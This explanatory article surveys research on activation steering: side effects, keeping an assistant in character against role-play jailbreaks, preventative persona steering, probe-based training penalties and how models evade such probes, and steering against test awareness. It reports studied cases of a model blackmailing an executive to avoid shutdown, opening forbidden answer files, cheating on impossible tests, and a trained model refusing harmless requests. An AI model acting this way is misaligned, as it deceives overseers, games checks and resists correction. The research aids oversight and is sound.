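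On either model, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage. To make the prompt, a language model turned each concept into a short instruction, which the program put before the question. The next table gives some results for the smaller model on 50 concepts. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scale, and the last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

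| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference of means does worst on nearly every measure. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, learns its vector by training and varies the strength from token to token. Its outputs expressed the concept much more than the prompted ones did, but they also strayed further from the question. Because A-PSR is designed to imitate the effect of a prompt, steering's best result here is partly due to prompting.

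In other languages, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but answers lost more relevance with 11 of 13 methods and more fluency with 9 of 13.

No steering method beat the prompt on both strength of expression and overall damage, although A-PSR reached a strength of expression that this prompt did not. The damage score also depends on giving eleven quite different harms equal weight. A bigger limitation is that every target in the test came with a description in words, which suits prompting. The experiments therefore don't show how the methods compare when a designer wants something hard to specify in words, such as a particular musical chord or a slightly dimmer lamp. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions better, respond better to steering, or both.

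### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

A user who asks for more thoroughness may get a longer answer with more caveats. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured how far such changes spread under steering for 67 behaviours, from concision to spotting harmful intent, on two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B.

They built a vector for each behaviour by difference of means and kept those that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors on the three models. For each vector, they ran 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths, all within the range where the text stayed readable. A language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength. The experiment used about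 128,000 answers per model.

Between a third and a half of all pairs of behaviours showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths, but the largest exceeded a full point. Random vectors shifted the scores by only about 0.007 points. Steering towards initiative on the smaller Gemma model changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

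About 64% of the variation in steering's effects lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse, so initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help rise and fall together. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern accounts for only 9% or 10% of the variation, so steering seems to tie together behaviours that normally vary more independently. However, the study doesn't compare steering with prompting. An instruction to be thorough would presumably also make a model explain more, and some of these "side effects" are what anyone making that request would expect.

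The effects between two traits are often one-way or opposite in sign. Steering towards thoroughness made the smaller Gemma model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

This undermines the common safety check of measuring the angle between two steering vectors and assuming they won't interfere if the angle is wide. The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A, so it can't predict two different effects. The best of several such measures explained only 23% of the variation. A wide angle between a vector and the refusal direction didn't predict that steering with that vector would leave refusals unchanged.

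### Predicting the side effects

Ong and colleagues found a better predictor by giving each behaviour a probe r as well as its steering vector v. The probe is the direction that best recognises the behaviour in ordinary text a few layers later. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, again from ordinary text. The predicted effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is

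(W v_A) · r_B

An example with two numbers shows how the two directions can disagree. Let W be the identity matrix, and let the vectors be:

| Behaviour | Steering vector v | Probe r |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Admitting uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness increases uncertainty, since (1, 0.5) · (0, 1) = 0.5, but steering towards uncertainty decreases thoroughness, since (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. Each vector still increases the behaviour it targets.

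This method needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model and no steering. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed by any steering vector helps more with that, but finding out requires steering the model many times.

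A forecast that is wrong about a quarter of the time is useful for little more than deciding what to test first. These figures also leave out about a third of the 67 behaviours, which the probes couldn't recognise reliably. All the scores come from language models. A second model agreed closely with the first, but human raters who didn't know which answers were which reproduced the ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The experiments show the spread of side effects clearly enough, but they give much weaker evidence about which effects people would notice.

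### What a prompt can't do

People who work on steering have several answers to the comparison with prompting. One is that steering has a numerically adjustable strength. A user can write "be a little more formal" in a prompt, but can't increase the prompt's strength by 10%, and stronger wording isn't guaranteed to have a stronger effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, whose results favour prompting, still see this adjustable strength as the reason to keep steering, because it lets users make a model express a concept more strongly if they are willing to accept the damage.

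Weak steering may even help. In their tests, some vectors at low strength improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Relying on this would be optimistic, because the gains come from the same entanglement that causes the harmful side effects.

The number of examples each method needs also matters. Prompting needs none. The difference of means did poorly overall, but it achieved much of its modest effect with only a few examples. A-PSR and LoRA needed many more to approach their best results.

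The most convincing cases for steering are those where instructions cause the problem or can't fix it. Herbster and colleagues steered against a system prompt that told the model to lie, which is a bit artificial, since anyone who can add a vector to a model can usually delete its system prompt too. They then applied a single honesty vector from the normal model to faults that came from training. It restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned across unrelated subjects. On AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to hide particular behaviours, it doubled the rate at which the hidden behaviour was revealed. Asking these models to be honest may not work, because training them to conceal something has, in effect, trained them to answer that request badly.

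## What control have developers gained over real systems?

Companies that build chatbots cannot fix every fault by adding an instruction, so researchers at or close to these companies have tried steering for four jobs: keeping a chatbot in character, controlling what it learns in training, finding out why it misbehaves, and testing it before release. Only its use in testing has become a regular part of preparing commercial models, at least at Anthropic. The other three uses are still being researched, mostly on open models far smaller than commercial ones.

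### Keeping the assistant in character

Developers train a chatbot to answer as a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far it has strayed from the assistant. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, including consultants, gamers and ghosts, and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, for 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded the answers that didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for that role. They did this for three open models, Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

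In all three models, the role vectors vary most along a direction that runs from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. Each model's ordinary answers lie almost at the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction, calculated by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the average activation for ordinary answers.

Steering away from the assistant makes a model more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the assistant along the same axis made models not yet trained as assistants talk more about being a therapist or a consultant, so the assistant seems to be built partly from helpful people in the original training text.

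Ordinary conversation can move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns. Coding and writing kept the model close to the assistant persona, while therapy-like talk and philosophical questions about AI moved it well away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. Models further from the assistant persona also answered harmful questions more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance only roughly predicts harmful answers, since the demon persona gave more of them than the angel persona, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

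To keep a model in its assistant role, the researchers stopped its activations from falling below a minimum along the assistant direction, a method they call activation capping. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded answers and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method with 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. These told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts had worked between 65% and 89% of the time on the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

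That is a large effect for such a small change, but at least a quarter of the jailbreaks still work. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor based on scores from these same tests, so new tests might show a smaller benefit. None of the four ability tests covers fiction, although requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that pulled models away from the assistant, so a novelist might notice a loss of quality that the tests missed.

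In one conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model encouraged them. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the floor in place, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. They don't claim that these answers are the best way to treat someone at risk, and they list making the method ready for production as an open problem.

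One reason capping isn't ready is that the axis varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide. The cosine was 0.969 between two separate English runs, 0.911 between Spanish and English, and only 0.378 between Swahili and English. English was also the only language in which the model's ordinary answers lay above the floor set for English. In the other 30, capping would affect ordinary answers, most strongly in the languages with the least text on the web.

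The direction transfers across languages better than the floor does. In nine languages, adding the axis cut the share of answers that gave harmful help under a role-playing jailbreak from 51% to 23%, and at high strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Yoo and colleagues relied on machine translations that no human had checked, and they did not measure how capping affects ordinary Swahili answers. Someone should measure that effect before an English floor goes into a product used worldwide.

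### Adding a trait to keep it out

Capping has to run every time the model does. A vector can also do its work during training and then disappear.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, in 2025. A program can extract one from just a written description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the method, which takes the difference of means between answers given in character with the trait and answers given in character without it.

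Developers can subtract an unwanted trait's vector from a model that has already picked up the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), adding the vector throughout training removes the pressure on the weights to move in that direction, so they never acquire the trait.

A small example shows why this could work. Let one number measure how sycophantic a model's answers are. It starts at 0, and the fine-tuning examples have a value of 3. Training minimises

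(w + s − 3)²

where w is what the weights contribute and s is the dose. With no dose, w rises to 3 and the model becomes sycophantic. With a dose of 3, the error is already zero and w stays at 0, so when the dose goes, so does the sycophancy. A dose of 2 lets a third of the trait in. A dose of 5 pushes w to −2, and the finished model would be more disagreeable than it was before. Real training has millions of directions in which to reduce its error, and the vector covers one.

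Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method, removes the direction from the activations during training instead of adding to it, so the model has to fit the examples without it. Both methods let developers train on data that contain the unwanted trait, which is useful when the data are otherwise good and nobody can filter out the bad parts.

Preventative steering is well regarded because it preserves a model's abilities. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen and Arditi did not test whether the finished models still refuse harmful requests, and sets out to test this on three models. The concern is reasonable because steering towards one behaviour usually shifts many others.

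### Rewarding the right method

The AI company Goodfire has put internal signals into the training objective. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) object that a reward for success is the same however the model succeeded. They distinguish two rules that a developer might want to add. One forbids a model to express a concept, such as harmful advice, and the other forbids it to rely on a concept. Under the second rule, a program that screens résumés may register an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its score on it.

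They tested the first rule with number puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equaled a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A file contained the exact value, but the model was told not to open it. A correct answer earned 1 point on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the model had opened the file.

Under this reward, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten rounds of training. Fel and colleagues then used a probe on the activations to score each attempt for signs of forbidden actions. They compared each score with those of 31 other attempts and took up to 0.4 points off the reward for each standard deviation above the average. The model almost stopped opening the file, and the share of honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. Discarding the attempts that had opened the file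 worked in only one of three runs.

"Honest" slightly overstates the result, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model that learned this pattern counted as honest. The result shows that the penalty stopped the model from using the forbidden method, as it was meant to, but not that the model used the method a person would have intended.

The more impressive result is that the lesson carried over. The researchers gave the trained models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden answer file, and no further training:

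| Training on the number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model itself | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a separate, frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Both tasks involve a forbidden file containing the answer, so generalizing from one to the other is a smaller step than "puzzles to chess" suggests.

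The second rule is hard to apply because it requires measuring how much the model relies on a concept. Fel and colleagues' most successful measure combines how much of the concept an activation contains with how strongly the output would respond if that amount changed. Training penalises the square of this measure. If the output wouldn't respond at all, the penalty is zero, even if the model clearly represents the concept.

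They applied this to a case of sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model. After training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, the model gave in more often when a user told it that its answer to a factual question was wrong. Yet a judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training answers, and it was more common in the rejected ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs hardly helped. The likely cause is that most preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and most rejected ones from a tiny one. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and training on pairs teaches the differences between the two models, even when no single answer shows the trait.

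With the penalty, OLMo's sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept almost all of its benchmark gains. This worked at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same vector did moderately well. Filtering the data, penalising individual answers and adding an instruction during training did no better than training more gently, which reduces both the sycophancy and the benchmark gains.

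The same idea helped with medical images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues built a training set in which the drain and the disease always appeared together. An ordinary classifier was 33% accurate on the group of patients it classified worst, compared with 56% after training on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain closed most of this gap. In some versions, a language model identified the suspicious features without any labels for drains, and the classifier matched or beat balanced training. But each group in the final test had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

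The biggest question is whether the method works on larger models. Booth's *TIME* article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, puts the tested models at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. That may be right, but the company has a commercial interest because it sells interpretability tools, and nobody has yet shown that this holds for this method.

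### Does training on a signal spoil it?

Developers want probes to monitor models. If training penalizes what a probe detects, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving in a way the probe no longer detects. For this reason, some researchers treat training on internal signals as taboo.

Training could make a probe fail without removing the distinction it detects. Suppose a harmful answer has the activation (2, 1), a harmless one has (0, 1), and the probe reads the first number. If training changes the harmful activation to (0, 3), the probe gives both answers a zero, though the model still distinguishes them by the second number. A new probe fitted to the new activations would catch the harmful answer. In a worse case, harmful answers produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and harmless ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No single direction separates them, but the product of the two numbers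 does.

Fel and colleagues saw both kinds of escape, the second in a small image experiment. In language models they mostly saw the first, and it depended on how training used the probe's score. If a developer treats the score as a plain number attached to each answer, training only changes which answers the model tends to give. But if training also adjusts the activations that the probe reads, the model can lower the score without changing the answer.

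They compared the two on harmful requests, partly by rerunning an earlier method of the second kind. This table gives results for Mistral-7B. Harm is a judge's score from 0 to 1. The last column gives the chance that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one; random guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Harm | Unseen safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
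| None | 0.70 | 91% | 87% |
| On a judge's preferences | 0.25 | 91% | 86% |
| Through the probe's activations | 0.16 | 91% | 64% |
| On a score from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 84% |

Using the frozen copy led to the least harm and kept the probe useful. The resulting model also refused a third of the harmless requests, which Fel and colleagues play down as "a few more refusals". With still longer training, the answers became moralising speeches that scored low for harm.

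Training through the activations damaged the original probe, as people had feared. After 400 rounds it scored 30%, ranking harmful answers *below* harmless ones, though a freshly fitted probe still scored 83% to 87%. The number puzzles showed the same pattern. The old probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when training could change the activations it read, but stayed between 87% and 90% when it couldn't. A new probe reached 97% or more.

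So anyone who knew to refit the probe, and had labelled examples to do it with, could still recover the information. In the puzzles, those examples came from the original model, because the trained one had almost stopped opening the file. These tests don't show whether a refitted probe would recognise a new kind of cheating.

The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this line of work by arguing that training tends to take the easiest path, so evading a penalty only has to be harder than behaving well. Its greater concern is with methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because they keep selecting for whatever the latest probe misses, while a fixed penalty leaves one way round. In Goodfire's harm experiments, though, the original probe decayed about as much with refitting as without it.

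### What raised the rate of blackmail

Developers can also use steering to test an explanation of a model's behavior. A direction that is active whenever a model misbehaves might cause the misbehavior or merely accompany it, and changing the direction should help them tell which.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, Claude acted as an email assistant and learned from the company's mail that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The "desperate" direction became strongly active while the model was weighing its options and fell back once it returned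 to ordinary emails.

Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The effect of anger depended on the amount, in a way that a single misalignment score would not have shown. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

The same "desperate" vector increased cheating on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and the "calm" vector reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical, so a person who read only the text would have seen nothing odd. This is a good argument for Anthropic's suggestion to use these vectors as an early warning.

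The experiments show that the directions can change the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about why an unsteered Claude blackmails anyone, for the same reason that successfully editing a fact didn't show where it was stored. The activity during the blackmail runs provides some of the missing evidence. The scenario was artificial, and the model was an earlier, unreleased snapshot. According to The Decoder, the released version rarely behaves this way. The names are labels for directions, and Anthropic doesn't offer them as evidence that Claude feels anything.

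### Testing a model that recognises a test

If a model represents that it is in a safety test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. Anthropic addresses this by finding directions for this awareness, steering against them and running the tests again. The system cards it publishes with its models have included such experiments since the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* in 2025, which covers both single scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour and longer audits.

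For Claude Opus 4.6, the steered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, while other scores changed little. The system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to take part in real-world misuse than the tests suggest. Or it may detect misuse, in tests and in real use, partly by noticing that a request looks contrived, in which case steering removed a useful skill. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to test which explanation is right.

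According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, summarised in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic used three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and faking good behaviour. Steering against them again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered Mythos still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In about 29% of the audits, there were signs inside the model that it recognised a test. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that steering had a modest effect on deception and important omissions, slightly larger than in earlier models.

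These numbers are only partly reassuring. Steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned a test more than it reduced the unspoken signs of awareness, so some awareness probably remained. Steering also puts a model in an unusual internal state, so it may differ from the same model in ordinary use for reasons unrelated to tests.

Models' awareness of tests is a growing problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes this awareness as significant and adds that the models don't always put it into words. Testers depend more on a model's activations when it writes less down.

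### What runs in products

A program may well be monitoring the internal activations of the model behind a commercial chatbot. Booth reports that Anthropic uses such programs, called probes, as guardrails that flag problems before an answer reaches the user. Goodfire lists an October 2025 deployment with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, in which probes built on a sparse autoencoder detect personal data. These systems read activations but don't change them.

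Changing a model's activations while customers use it is much rarer. The best-known case, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), was a research demonstration that was online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic also steers commercial models in tests, but only to bring out behaviour it does not want in its products, and customers never use the steered versions.

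This caution is understandable. A company can check or ignore a false alarm from a probe, but a mistake in a steering vector changes the answer itself. And if a developer can build the correction into the weights during training, as preventative steering and Goodfire's penalties do, nothing extra has to run afterwards.

### Who holds the controls?

Like all steering, these methods need access to a model's internals. Developers and people who run open models have this access, but ordinary chatbot users don't. People can use it to weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them.

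Ordinary users can also move a model along the same axes through what they write. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and it complied with a series of unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's activations drifted back towards the assistant persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. But users cannot fix the model's position, whether they want it to stay near the assistant persona or away from it.

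Developers who set a floor on the Assistant Axis decide for users what counts as normal. The floor enforces the character they trained, as measured on answers in whichever language they used. This protects users in distress but may frustrate novelists, and neither group can see the setting.

Similarly, outsiders who can submit inputs to a company's model can check the company's claims about it, but they can't change the results. Anyone allowed to submit résumés to a screening model can send two that differ only in gender and compare the scores. Fel and colleagues' claim that an external judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it, is therefore too strong. But a rejected applicant who shows that the model is unfair still has to ask the company to fix it.

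Companies could share some of this control without publishing their weights. Goodfire rents its tools to other AI firms, so a business may not need its own interpretability team. A chatbot could also give users a few tested settings, such as how formal it is or how readily it agrees. Anthropic briefly let the public use a version of Claude steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge, but the company chose both the concept and the strength of the steering.
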